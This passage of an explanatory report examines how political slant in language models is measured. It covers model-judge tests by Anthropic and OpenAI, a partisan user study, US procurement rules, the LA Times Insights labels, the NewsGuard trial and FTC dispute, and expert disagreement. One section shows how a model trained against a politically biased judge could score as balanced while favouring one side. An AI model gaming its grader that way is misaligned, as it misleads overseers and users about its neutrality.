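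Anthropic also checked whether different judges gave the six models similar overall scores. The scores from Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 correlated at 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing perspectives and 0.82 for refusals. For the two Claude judges, the correlations were above 0.99, 0.89 and 0.91. With only six models, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.86 runs from about 0.16 to 0.98.

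Llama 4's low score also strongly influences such correlations. Suppose a second judge gave Llama 4 the same 66 percent as in the main test but reversed the order of the other five models, with GPT-5 at 97 percent and Gemini at 89. The two judges' scores would still have a Pearson correlation of 0.90. A high correlation could therefore arise just because both judges put Llama 4 far below the rest.

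For opposing perspectives, some of the agreement between Claude and GPT-5 comes from adjusting the cut-off. Anthropic could read probabilities from Claude, but GPT-5 gave only its verdicts. Anthropic therefore lowered Claude's cut-off on this criterion from 0.5 to 0.1, to match GPT-5's verdicts as closely as possible.

Claude and GPT-5 differed most when grading Llama 4's even-handedness. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, for example saying only that the issue is complex and people have different views. In others, both answers were helpful but one was noticeably more persuasive or clearer.

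The two judges disagreed because they applied the same written definition of even-handedness differently. GPT-5 graded courteous non-answers as fair, while Claude's grades depended on whether both sides got the same amount of help. Claude's interpretation is closer to Anthropic's criterion, which gives a low score to a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and only bullet points for the other.

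### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's test, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), came out a month before Anthropic's and grades answers one at a time instead of in pairs. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral prompt about the Mexican border is a question about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins with the claim that the country is being invaded.

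The judge was GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. It scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- repeating and amplifying the user's political stance
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

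OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and reports that the GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias. The models stayed close to neutral on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts affected the answers more than charged conservative ones. This may be because the models go along with liberal users more readily, or because the liberal prompts were more provocative, since it is hard to write two equally charged sets.

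OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it wants, and even these did not score zero. Either they contained some bias or the judge found bias where there was none. In both cases, comparing a model's score with the reference answers' score is more informative than comparing it with zero. For example, if the reference answers averaged 0.05, a model that scored 0.08 would be 0.03 away from OpenAI's standard.

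OpenAI used the reference answers to check scores while refining the judge's instructions, but the post gives no figure for how often the judge agrees with people. Since OpenAI wrote both the reference answers and the grading instructions, a judge that scored the reference answers well would be applying the company's idea of neutrality, which might differ from users' ideas of it.

The company also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all responses, or fewer than 100,000 per billion, show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1 percent of responses concerned politics, up to 1 percent of those could be biased, and if only 0.1 percent did, up to 10 percent could be.

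The estimate also depends on how many biased answers the judge misses. If the judge caught only half of them, the estimate would be half the true rate. Biased answers are so rare that people checking a few hundred random answers by hand would probably find none. To measure how many the judge misses, they would have to check many political answers that it had rated as unbiased.

The two companies' tests can give opposite results for the same behavior. A chatbot that encouraged angry liberals and angry conservatives equally would score as even-handed on Anthropic's test, but OpenAI's judge would mark it down each time for amplifying the user's views. A model that wrote calm, balanced answers but argued slightly better for one side when asked to take sides could pass OpenAI's test and fail Anthropic's.

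### Can a developer's model grade its own family?

In OpenAI's test, GPT-5 thinking was both the judge and one of the four models graded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded its own answers in Anthropic's main results. A judge may favor writing that resembles its own.

Pairing the prompts gives some protection against this. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a judge's preference for that model's style should apply to both and not favor one political side. Anthropic's results also don't look like simple favoritism. Gemini and Grok scored slightly higher than both Claude models, and the Claude and GPT-5 judges disagreed most over Llama 4, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made.

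A political lean in the judge is a more serious problem because it affects the two answers differently. Let $d$ be how much better the liberal answer really is than the conservative one, and $b$ how much the judge overrates the liberal answer. If the judge calls two answers equal whenever the gap it perceives is smaller than $t$, a pair passes when

$$|d + b| < t$$

A judge might overrate liberal answers by 1 point and pass any pair of answers it scores less than 1.5 points apart. It would pass a pair in which the conservative answer is really 2 points better, because it would score the gap as 1, but fail a pair in which the liberal answer is 1 point better, because it would score that gap as 2. A model trained to pass this judge's test would end up arguing better for conservatives while scoring as perfectly balanced. If the judge overrated conservative answers, the same training would favor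 liberals.

Adding a judge from a second company would not reveal the error if both judges leaned the same way, as most of the models in Yang and Menczer's study did. A better check would be to give the judge pairs of answers, one liberal and one conservative, that people from both parties had found equally good. An unbiased judge would rate the two answers equally in most pairs, and in the rest it would rate the liberal answer higher about as often as the conservative one.

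Omissions are also hard for a judge model to detect, especially in OpenAI's test, because the judge has to generate the missing view itself. GPT-5 thinking probably learned much the same things as the GPT-5 models it graded, so it may miss the same arguments they did. Giving the judge a list of each side's main arguments, written by that side's supporters, could help it detect omissions.

Developers also choose the standard of neutrality and then train their models to meet it. Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that no one could identify it as liberal or conservative, and the judge Anthropic uses to grade slant is also a Claude model. A user who thinks a fair answer should sometimes take a position would disagree with both Claude's answers and the judge's grades.

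The main argument for using a model as judge is that it makes large, repeated tests practical. Anthropic had used a manual version of its test since February 2025, but it writes that covering thousands of prompts that way would take too much labor. Developers who want to reduce slant need a measure they can apply to every new version of a model. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test with a different judge. OpenAI's post includes only an outline of its grading instructions and a few example prompts, which makes its results harder to check.

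### Asking users of both parties

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare anonymous answers from 24 language models head to head and assess their slant, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The answers covered 30 political topics, and the participants made 180,126 judgments in total, or about 18 each.

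Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They found Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Anthropic's test later in 2025 also gave Gemini a higher score than GPT-5, but it measured something different from the user study, which was published before GPT-5 came out.

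This approach avoids the circularity of self-grading. The result is also harder to dismiss because both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant. If only Republicans had seen one, their ratings might have reflected their own distance from the center, but Democrats had no obvious partisan reason to see it.

Perceived slant can differ from actual slant. An accurate answer about who won a disputed election may look biased to the loser's supporters. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly avoided this problem by choosing topics that depend more on values than on facts, but a test of everyday political questions would have to include factual disputes. A developer that relied only on user ratings could improve its scores by making true statements vaguer.

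When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and users saw less slant, particularly Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. Some ambivalence may be appropriate on questions of values. But users could also see a polite answer with no content as neutral, which is how the GPT-5 judge rated such an answer in Anthropic's test.

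Users also can't easily see what an answer leaves out. Someone who has never heard a good argument against rent control won't notice when it's missing, and such omissions may influence people most because nobody objects to them. Users in this study compared different models' answers to the same question, so they couldn't see whether a model would have helped someone on the other side equally well. Anthropic designed its paired prompts to test this.

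User ratings would be especially useful for checking a model judge. Democrats, Republicans and independents could grade a few hundred of Anthropic's pairs without knowing which model wrote them. Their ratings would show how often Sonnet 4.5 agrees with people, whether it agrees with one party more than the other, and whether people consider a polite non-answer fair. This would be much cheaper than having thousands of people rate every new model, and researchers could repeat it when political debates change.

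### Later model reports and government contracts

Anthropic has continued to report on political slant when it releases models. Its June 2026 report and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released that September, both have a section called "Political bias and even-handedness" and a separate one on election integrity. The company ran most of the September report's evaluations itself. Four of the six models in the 2025 test scored between 94 and 97 percent, so the same test could show little improvement in newer models.

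Federal contracting rules in the United States now also address slant in language models. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only models that follow two "unbiased AI principles," truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on the order, requires agencies to put both principles into new contracts for language models but does not specify how to measure either one.

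Vought's rules require agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user resources, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias evaluations. Vought gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example, but he does not set a passing score or say who or what should grade the answers.

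The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a contract clause that requires vendors to run documented evaluations for ideological bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and to verify each year that they still comply. The department can withhold payment from a vendor that fails to correct a violation and ultimately end the contract.

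The Department of Energy's clause also changes what neutrality means. Trump's order forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments, while the clause forbids a system to "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint by default, whatever its developers intended. A model that accidentally picked up a political lean from its training data could therefore comply with the order but violate the clause. Enforcing the clause requires a measurement, but the department sets no threshold for how large a difference counts as systematic.

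The final AI contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" toward factual, objective answers (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may still run automated assessments for bias and "unsolicited ideological content," and may suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

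The next day, the Pentagon issued its own guidance with template contract language. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the templates let each part of the department adapt the requirements to its own purchases, but does not mention a common test.

According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, an earlier GSA draft would have let the government test models without warning and with benchmarks of its own choosing. A coalition led by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argued that the draft did not explain how developers should measure objectivity, and that undefined standards of neutrality invite political misuse. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall, one of the three researchers behind the user study, makes a similar complaint about the administration's policy.

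Writing one test into law has drawbacks. Vendors could train their models to pass it without making them more neutral in other conversations, and a model that summarizes cybersecurity incidents has little need for the same political test as one that answers questions from the public. But without an agreed measure, the result can depend on who runs the test. In Anthropic's evaluation, with Claude as the judge, GPT-5 would have missed a 90 percent pass mark by one point.

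The GSA's clause may raise this problem each time a vendor updates a model. Contractors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias in a model's output, so they need a way to detect such changes. If an update made a model's answers to one side vaguer but still polite, a contractor using Claude as the judge might have to report it, while a contractor using GPT-5 might find nothing to report.

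## Credibility and slant labels shown to the public

Most readers see a rating only as a label, such as a colored icon beside a search result or the words "center left" on a newspaper column, and never see the criteria and statistics behind it. A publisher can use a language model to label every article. The Los Angeles Times began labeling its opinion pieces this way in March 2025.

### Insights at the Los Angeles Times

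The feature, Insights, covers the paper's Voices articles, which include columns, editorials, reviews and other commentary. Software from Particle, an AI company, places each article at one of five points from left to right. Insights also uses the AI search company Perplexity to summarize the article's ideas, and it lists different views on the topic. No editor checks the results before publication, according to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*. The paper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, said that more varied viewpoints would help readers "navigate the issues facing this nation."

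The first trouble came over a column by Gustavo Arellano marking a hundred years since Anaheim, a city near Los Angeles, removed Ku Klux Klan members from its city council. Arellano held up the removal as an example of how to fight white supremacy. Under "different views on the topic," Insights added that local histories occasionally presented the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat." It also cited unnamed critics who thought attention to the Klan's past distracted from modern Anaheim. A New York Times reporter spotted the text, and the Los Angeles Times removed Insights from the column on March 4, the day after the launch.

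Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion* (2025) reports that some at the paper thought the backlash was overblown. Managing editor Hector Becerra told staff that the text had not defended the Klan but was so awkwardly written that people misread it. Arellano pointed out that news reports had left off the last four words, "minimizing its ideological threat." With those words, the sentence can be read as criticizing the local histories for playing down the danger.

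This defense is reasonable for the sentence itself but does not excuse its placement. Some local histories may well have described the Klan this way, in which case a fact-checker would find nothing false. But Insights put the sentence under a heading for views different from Arellano's, so readers had reason to take it as a reply to a column against white supremacy. The format probably contributed to the problem, because a tool that must list opposing views for every column will search for them even when a column condemns the Klan.

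The complaints concerned only the generated text, so the episode is not evidence about the accuracy of the political labels. Euronews (2025) describes two columns that Insights labeled center left. One was by Jackie Calmes, and the opposing view generated for it was that President Trump's actions lack the "systemic violence and ideological coherence" of Hitler's regime. In the other, LZ Granderson criticized the administration for removing LGBTQ+ symbols from government bodies. Some readers would probably call both columns left, but they could not show that the center-left label was wrong, because *L.A. Times Insights*, the Los Angeles Times' short description of the feature, does not define the five positions.

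The label and the text need separate tests, because a tool could do well on one and badly on the other. To test the label, readers from both parties could place a hundred columns on the same five-point scale without seeing the software's answer. Their ratings would show whether the software disagrees with people more than they disagree with each other. To test the text, an editor would check each statement against its cited source and ask people who hold the opposing view whether they recognize their view in the text.

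The Los Angeles Times was still using Insights on opinion pieces in April 2025. Soon-Shiong had also wanted a "bias meter" like the ones AllSides displays, but the paper never launched it. "Thank God there is no real bias meter," Becerra said at a staff meeting that month, according to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*. Insights was similar to such a meter, however, because it already placed each opinion piece on a scale from left to right.

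Some critics made objections that would apply even if the labels were accurate. Mariel Garza, a former editorials editor at the newspaper, told the Associated Press that writers might resent being sorted into simple categories and that a bias meter insults readers' intelligence, Deseret News reports. Benton (2025), in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, argues that the labels make opinion pieces less persuasive by "increasing the cost of changing your mind." A conservative who sees "center left" above a column knows that agreeing with it means siding with the other camp. This is plausible, and the newspaper could test it by hiding the label from a random half of its readers and asking both halves what they thought of the argument. A similar experiment could test Soon-Shiong's hope that Insights would broaden readers' outlook.

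### What labels do to readers

*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) reports a large randomized trial of labels for whole news sites, based on human ratings. The researchers surveyed American adults in May and June 2020 and offered a random group of them an incentive to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which showed a green or red shield for each rated news site in search results, in social media feeds and on the site itself. Of the 3,862 people who took the first survey, 3,337 also took the second. The researchers also had records of almost 12 million website visits by 968 participants.

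They looked for changes in what people read, how much they trusted the media, how they felt about the other party and how cynical they were about politics. They also asked participants to judge ten widely circulated statements about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, six of them false. On average, the extension had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is usually called small, and the estimated effects were below 0.08 for reading and below 0.03 for belief in the statements.

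These averages include people who were encouraged to install the extension but didn't, which dilutes any effect on actual users. The usual correction is

$$\text{effect on users} = \frac{\text{difference between the two groups}}{\text{share installed, encouraged group} - \text{share installed, other group}}$$

About 1 percent of the comparison group already had the extension. Aslett and colleagues report that 80 percent of the encouraged group had it running at both the beginning and the end, but elsewhere they say 57 percent of those who finished the study installed it. The trial could detect average effects on reading of about 0.09 standard deviations or more. That corresponds to an effect on users of 0.11 standard deviations if the rate was 80 percent and 0.16 if it was 57 percent, so the conclusion that any average effect was small holds either way.

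The result was weak partly because most participants had little room to improve. More than 65 percent had visited no unreliable sites in the weeks before the trial, and the news participants read had an average NewsGuard score of 87.6 out of 100. Many may also have rarely seen the labels, since the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages. The researchers could not observe what people saw but did not click.

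The tenth of participants with the worst news diets did seem to benefit. The average score of the news they read rose by 5.4 percent while the extension was active and by 8.6 percent in the two weeks after the free version ended. Aslett and colleagues suggest the effect outlasted the labels because people had learned which sites to avoid. But this tenth was only about 97 of the 968 people, split between two groups, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. The result would be a good starting point for a trial that recruits heavy readers of unreliable sites.

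Among participants who installed the extension, 94 percent felt neutral or positive about it, and 41 percent liked it at least a little. Companies that sell labels can therefore report satisfied users even if the labels don't change what anyone reads or believes.

Labels on individual stories can have stronger effects, including harmful ones. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people political headlines with fact-checks written by an early ChatGPT model. The model correctly identified 90 percent of the false headlines, yet its fact-checks did not make participants better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by people did. Participants believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when the model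 gave an uncertain verdict.

A current model would probably mislabel fewer true headlines, which should reduce the first kind of harm. The second depends on how people interpret the label "unsure". Some may have taken it to mean that the headline had a fair chance of being true, when it meant only that the model had not classified it as true or false.

Missing labels can also mislead readers. *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), by Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. NewsGuard had rated more than 5,000 sites at the time of the trial, but a reader used to seeing red shields could have mistaken an unrated site for one that had passed. Language models could rate the sites that people haven't. But the sites that most often lack human ratings are little-known ones, and in the tests on obscure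 sites, the models were prone to confuse these with other organizations.

### What a label leaves out

Two sites can have the same score for different reasons. On NewsGuard's scale, a site that fails only the criteria on false content and responsible reporting gets 60 points. So does a site that fails only the criteria on corrections, separating news from opinion, disclosing ownership and labeling advertising. A reader who wants to know whether to believe a story should care much more about the first site's failings. But readers will see identical scores unless they click on the icon to open the report where NewsGuard explains each site's failings.

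A label also hides how close a rating was to the cut-off. Suppose repeated ratings of the same site would vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, about the value of NewsGuard's smallest criterion. The chance of a "reliable" label then depends on the site's average score:

| Site's average score | Chance of scoring 60 or more |
|---|---|
| 40 | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 57 | 27% |
| 62 | 66% |
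| 75 | 99.9% |

The 5-point spread is invented, but the pattern would be similar with any modest spread. A red or green icon is reliable for sites far from the cut-off but nearly arbitrary for sites close to it. Fox News had a green shield during the 2020 trial, but its 2022 score of 57 would have made the shield red. A reader who saw only the colors could have taken this for a collapse in quality. NewsGuard's later switch from colors to scores helps, although a score of 57 with no margin of error can still look more exact than it is.

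Readers usually see only one organization's rating, so they don't learn when others disagree. A browser tool could present Common Dreams as fairly reliable or as almost worthless, depending on whose rating it used, with the same apparent certainty either way. Slant labels have the same problem. Whether a newspaper is labeled "center left" may depend on which model is used; models gave the BBC's coverage conflicting labels, for example.

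A better label for Common Dreams could give a range and the main reason for it, such as "rated 3 to 75 out of 100; raters disagree about its partisanship." The 2024 headline experiment suggests that people may take a vague expression of doubt as partial approval. Giving the reason might prevent this by showing whether the raters doubted the site's facts or only disliked its politics. Designers would have to test such labels on readers, because longer labels are easier to ignore.

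### The dispute over NewsGuard

Advertisers use NewsGuard's ratings to decide where to place ads, so a low score can cost a publisher money even if readers ignore it. NewsGuard also licenses its ratings to AI companies, whose chatbots can use them to choose among sources. This complicates research on model judges, because if a developer has given a chatbot NewsGuard's data, the chatbot's agreement with NewsGuard is not evidence that it can evaluate news by itself.

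Conservative politicians and publishers accuse NewsGuard of political bias. Brendan Carr, now chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, complained to technology companies in November 2024 that NewsGuard had rated Chinese Communist Party propaganda as more credible than American publications. NewsGuard responds to accusations of bias by saying that it applies the same nine apolitical criteria to every site.

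Under NewsGuard's criteria, a state outlet could score higher than an American one without NewsGuard trusting it. An outlet that names its government owner, its editors and its authors and labels its advertising gets 25 points for transparency, and 35 in total if it also avoids deceptive headlines. An American site that hides its owner and publishes misleading headlines and false stories could easily score less. Both would be far below 60, so NewsGuard would call both unreliable. Critics can reasonably object to giving a government's propaganda outlet credit for admitting who owns it, but that is an objection to how the criteria are weighted, and it would apply to any equally open state-run outlet.

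One way to test NewsGuard for political bias is to compare its scores with those of other raters on the sites whose scores are in dispute. Newsmax, a conservative outlet, has objected to its NewsGuard rating, but Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes and the fact-checkers in Lin and colleagues' data all scored it below the equivalent of NewsGuard's cut-off. This agreement is evidence against a bias unique to NewsGuard's analysts, but it does not rule out a bias that all these raters share.

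The dispute became a legal one when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency for competition and consumer protection, began investigating NewsGuard. On May 20, 2025, it sent the company a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which strongly sides with NewsGuard, quotes the company as saying that the demand covered all documents about the ratings, the names of all customers, and reporters' notes and sources. NewsGuard says that it attended ten meetings over seven months and handed over more than 40,000 pages, and that the agency never identified the violation it suspected.

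The FTC instead describes the investigation as an antitrust matter about possible collusion in digital advertising, according to *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026). In January 2026, its staff narrowed the demand to a handful of items and treated the rest as satisfied. NewsGuard filed its *Petition to Quash* (2026) the next day, arguing that the demand was retaliation for protected speech and asking the agency to withdraw it. The FTC rejected that argument.

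The FTC also used the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and IPG to restrict NewsGuard. It approved the deal under a settlement that bars them from doing business with NewsGuard, as Koenig (2026) reports in *News-Rating Biz Escalates Fight Against 'Retaliatory' FTC Deal*. This could harm NewsGuard more than a request for documents, since it removes potential customers whatever the investigation finds.

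NewsGuard sued on February 6, 2026, in the federal court in Washington, arguing that the investigation and the settlement both punish it for its opinions. According to the complaint, the company has less than 0.1 percent of the market for "brand safety" services, which keep ads away from unsuitable content. If that is right, NewsGuard probably could not distort competition alone. But a small market share would not settle a case about collusion, because advertisers could agree to avoid certain sites and use a small company's list to do it.

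The main factual question in the case is whether the agency acted because it suspected collusion or because it disliked the ratings. The case does not depend on whether the ratings are accurate. American law protects opinions about news outlets even when they are unfair, so even if NewsGuard were shown to lean left, the government could not punish it for that. Fair ratings also would not excuse advertisers who had illegally agreed on a boycott.

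Judge Dabney Friedrich seemed doubtful about NewsGuard's argument at a hearing, according to Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*. By May 29, NewsGuard was asking the federal appeals court in Washington to speed up its appeal (Perlman, 2026, *NewsGuard Wants Appeal Over FTC 'Retaliation' Fast-Tracked*), so the lower court had presumably not given it the protection it wanted. The appeals court heard the case in October 2026. The judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what kind of harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

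### The FTC's draft statement on AI accuracy

In July 2026, the agency turned to slant in AI systems themselves. The FTC (2026) asked for public comments on a draft policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy," which President Trump had ordered it to write in December 2025. The commissioners voted 2–0 to approve the request, and the comment period ended on July 31. A policy statement creates no new legal duties. The agency uses it to tell companies how it intends to enforce existing law, here Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices.

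The draft argues that consumers reasonably expect truthful and accurate answers because AI companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly," that their systems aim to produce the best output possible. Under this argument, a company that secretly steers its system toward an ideological goal fails to meet that expectation, and it deceives consumers if the steering affects their decisions. In passages quoted in *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (Masnick, 2026), the draft adds that steering may be deceptive even when a company does it to comply with a state law.

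PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the draft policy excludes wrong answers caused by a model's technical limits and targets deliberate design choices. Its example is a company that trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts and doesn't tell users. A political lean that a model picked up by accident from its training data therefore seems exempt, although users would get the same slanted answers.

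The FTC would, in effect, require some chatbots to carry a slant label. Companies could avoid liability by disclosing their aims, but the disclosure would have to be clear and conspicuous, and a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The further a system departed from what consumers expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure would have to be.

Some commenters support the agency's general role. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), argues that the integrity of AI systems is becoming a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical guidance. Sayyed (2026) agrees that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and cites earlier cases over false claims about AI performance. Those cases involved explicit claims that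 someone could check.

The draft also infers a promise of undistorted answers from general marketing, which is its weakest step. It cites slogans such as Anthropic's "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion," and a figure that more than 90 percent of users don't check AI answers further. That figure shows that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about the developer's goals. The agency could show consumers the advertisements and ask what they would expect from the product. Such a survey could cover each product and use separately, which is how ACT, a trade group for app developers, wants expectations judged. For example, a person who uses an AI tool to write campaign speeches presumably doesn't expect it to be neutral.

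The most detailed objection comes from three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026). They argue that no unsteered model exists for the FTC to use as a comparison. After a model learns from large amounts of text, developers train it further to answer questions and behave usefully, which requires choosing which answers are better. The groups accept that individual claims in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, but they consider accuracy meaningless for a model as a whole, as it is for a search engine's ranking.

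This objection succeeds against the idea of a neutral baseline, but it does not cover every case. If a company privately instructed its chatbot to deny a well-documented event while advertising the chatbot as truthful, the FTC could show that users had been misled by comparing the instruction with the advertisement, without needing a neutral model. The objection is stronger for contested questions, where the agency would have to decide which answer was accurate before it could call another answer steered. A slant test would not solve this. In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude and GPT-5 disagreed about which answers were even-handed, and a test that found a lean could not show whether the developer intended it.

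Critics also argue that the First Amendment bars the policy. The government has more freedom to regulate advertising than other speech, and TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, says the draft does not explain how the agency's authority over advertising could extend to a chatbot's answers. The three digital rights groups imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers claim to report the truth, and that any newspaper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or carry a permanent disclaimer. Most people would see that as censorship. The FTC could reply that it would act only when companies don't do what they advertise, but on political topics it could not determine that without judging the answers.

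According to the Cato Institute's *Public Comment re*, the FTC warned Apple News in February 2026 that its selection of news could deceive users. The comment accuses the agency of making itself an "arbiter of truth."

The draft's wording would cover undisclosed steering in either political direction, but the quoted examples all involve only one. Along with "historical injustices," they include companies that put "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy. The digital rights groups take this as proof that the policy targets one side's views. They also warn that a later commission could use the same authority against a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety, which should concern people who agree with the current examples.

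The draft also treats some efforts against discrimination as a source of inaccuracy. It cites Colorado's AI law, whose revised version takes effect in January 2027, and argues that companies might distort accurate outputs to avoid unequal results between groups. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, urges the agency to drop the statement, arguing that it wrongly assumes that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. Reducing bias can make a system more or less accurate. Correcting a hiring model that learned from managers who underrated women would improve its predictions of job performance, but forcing equal scores on groups whose measured results really differed would make the predictions worse.

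There is no sign yet of a final version, and the draft does not say how to distinguish ordinary safety training from ideological steering. If the FTC defined steering broadly, nearly every chatbot would need a disclaimer, and users could not tell a heavily steered model from a lightly steered one. Under a narrow definition, models without disclaimers could look neutral, much as unmarked headlines seemed more accurate once others carried warnings. The NewsGuard trial gives little reason to expect that a permanent notice would change what most people believe, and the agency could test that before requiring one.

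## What expert disagreement means for using a model as judge

Experts disagree for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. For example, averaging many ratings reduces the effect of random mistakes but doesn't resolve disagreement about what "slant" means. The reasons also affect how to interpret a model judge's results, because imperfect agreement with experts can come from faults in the judge's ratings or in the experts' ratings.

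### Four kinds of disagreement

| Kind | Example from news ratings | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different definitions | NewsGuard asks whether an outlet discloses its owners, while the Global Disinformation Index counts its sources of revenue | Raters agree much more once they use the same definition | State the definition |
| Different cut-offs | Three models labeled the BBC's coverage differently, but all placed the Guardian to its left | Raters agree on the order but not on how many items to flag | Publish the score, not just the label |
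| Random error | A site near NewsGuard's cut-off of 60 could pass one review and fail the next | Ratings change when someone repeats them | Average more raters |
| Bias shared by all raters | Five models confused a Lyme disease charity's site with that of an animal law group | Raters agree with one another but not with outside evidence | Add raters with different biases |

It makes sense to settle definitions first, because the average of two raters who measure different things has no clear meaning. But it can be hard to tell whether raters are using different definitions or different cut-offs. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026), three models judged how five others wrote about 500 contested historical events. The judges decided whether each answer was closer to a factual account or to a revisionist one, such as a government's denial of an atrocity. On neutral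 prompts, Gemma 3 flagged 18 percent of Grok 3 mini's answers as revisionist and Qwen3 flagged 8 percent, but the two judges ranked the five models in nearly the same order, which suggests that they used different cut-offs.

The order changed on prompts that asked for the revisionist version. Gemma flagged about 90 percent of the answers from GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 3 mini, its highest rate for any model. The other two judges flagged 72 to 77 percent of the same answers, their lowest rates for any model. Changing a judge's cut-off cannot reverse its ranking of the models, so Gemma probably applied a different standard to these answers, for instance to those that complied with the request but added a caveat.

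Bias that all raters share is the hardest to notice because it causes no disagreement among them. Agreement between similar judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. This limits what Anthropic can conclude from models agreeing on 92 percent of political answer pairs, compared with 85 percent for people. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that two Claude models chose the same label for 81 percent of 51,279 messages from AI agents, but they might have agreed only because they were alike.

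The researchers therefore added judges from other developers, chosen for their agreement with people rather than with the Claude judges. By this check, the original labels were too lenient on 1 of 52 messages from Claude models and 6 of 128 from other models. These results show no sign of favoritism toward Claude models, but with so few messages, the test could reliably detect a bias only if it affected about 19 percent or more of the Claude messages.

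### The agreement ceiling

Even a perfect judge can't fully agree with experts who make mistakes. In the earlier formula for two raters, each score was an item's quality plus a random error, and the raters correlated at $r = \sigma_q^2 / (\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2)$. Here, quality means whatever experts in general see in an item. A perfect model scores it with no error, so its correlation with a single expert is

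$$r_{\max} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q \sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}} = \sqrt{r}$$

This is the agreement ceiling. If single experts correlate at 0.7, a perfect model reaches only √0.7, or about 0.84, with any one of them. The ceiling is higher than 0.7 because only one of the two sets of scores now contains errors. It rises further if the reference rating is an average of several experts, whose errors partly cancel out:

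| Experts in the reference rating | Perfect model | One more expert, not in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

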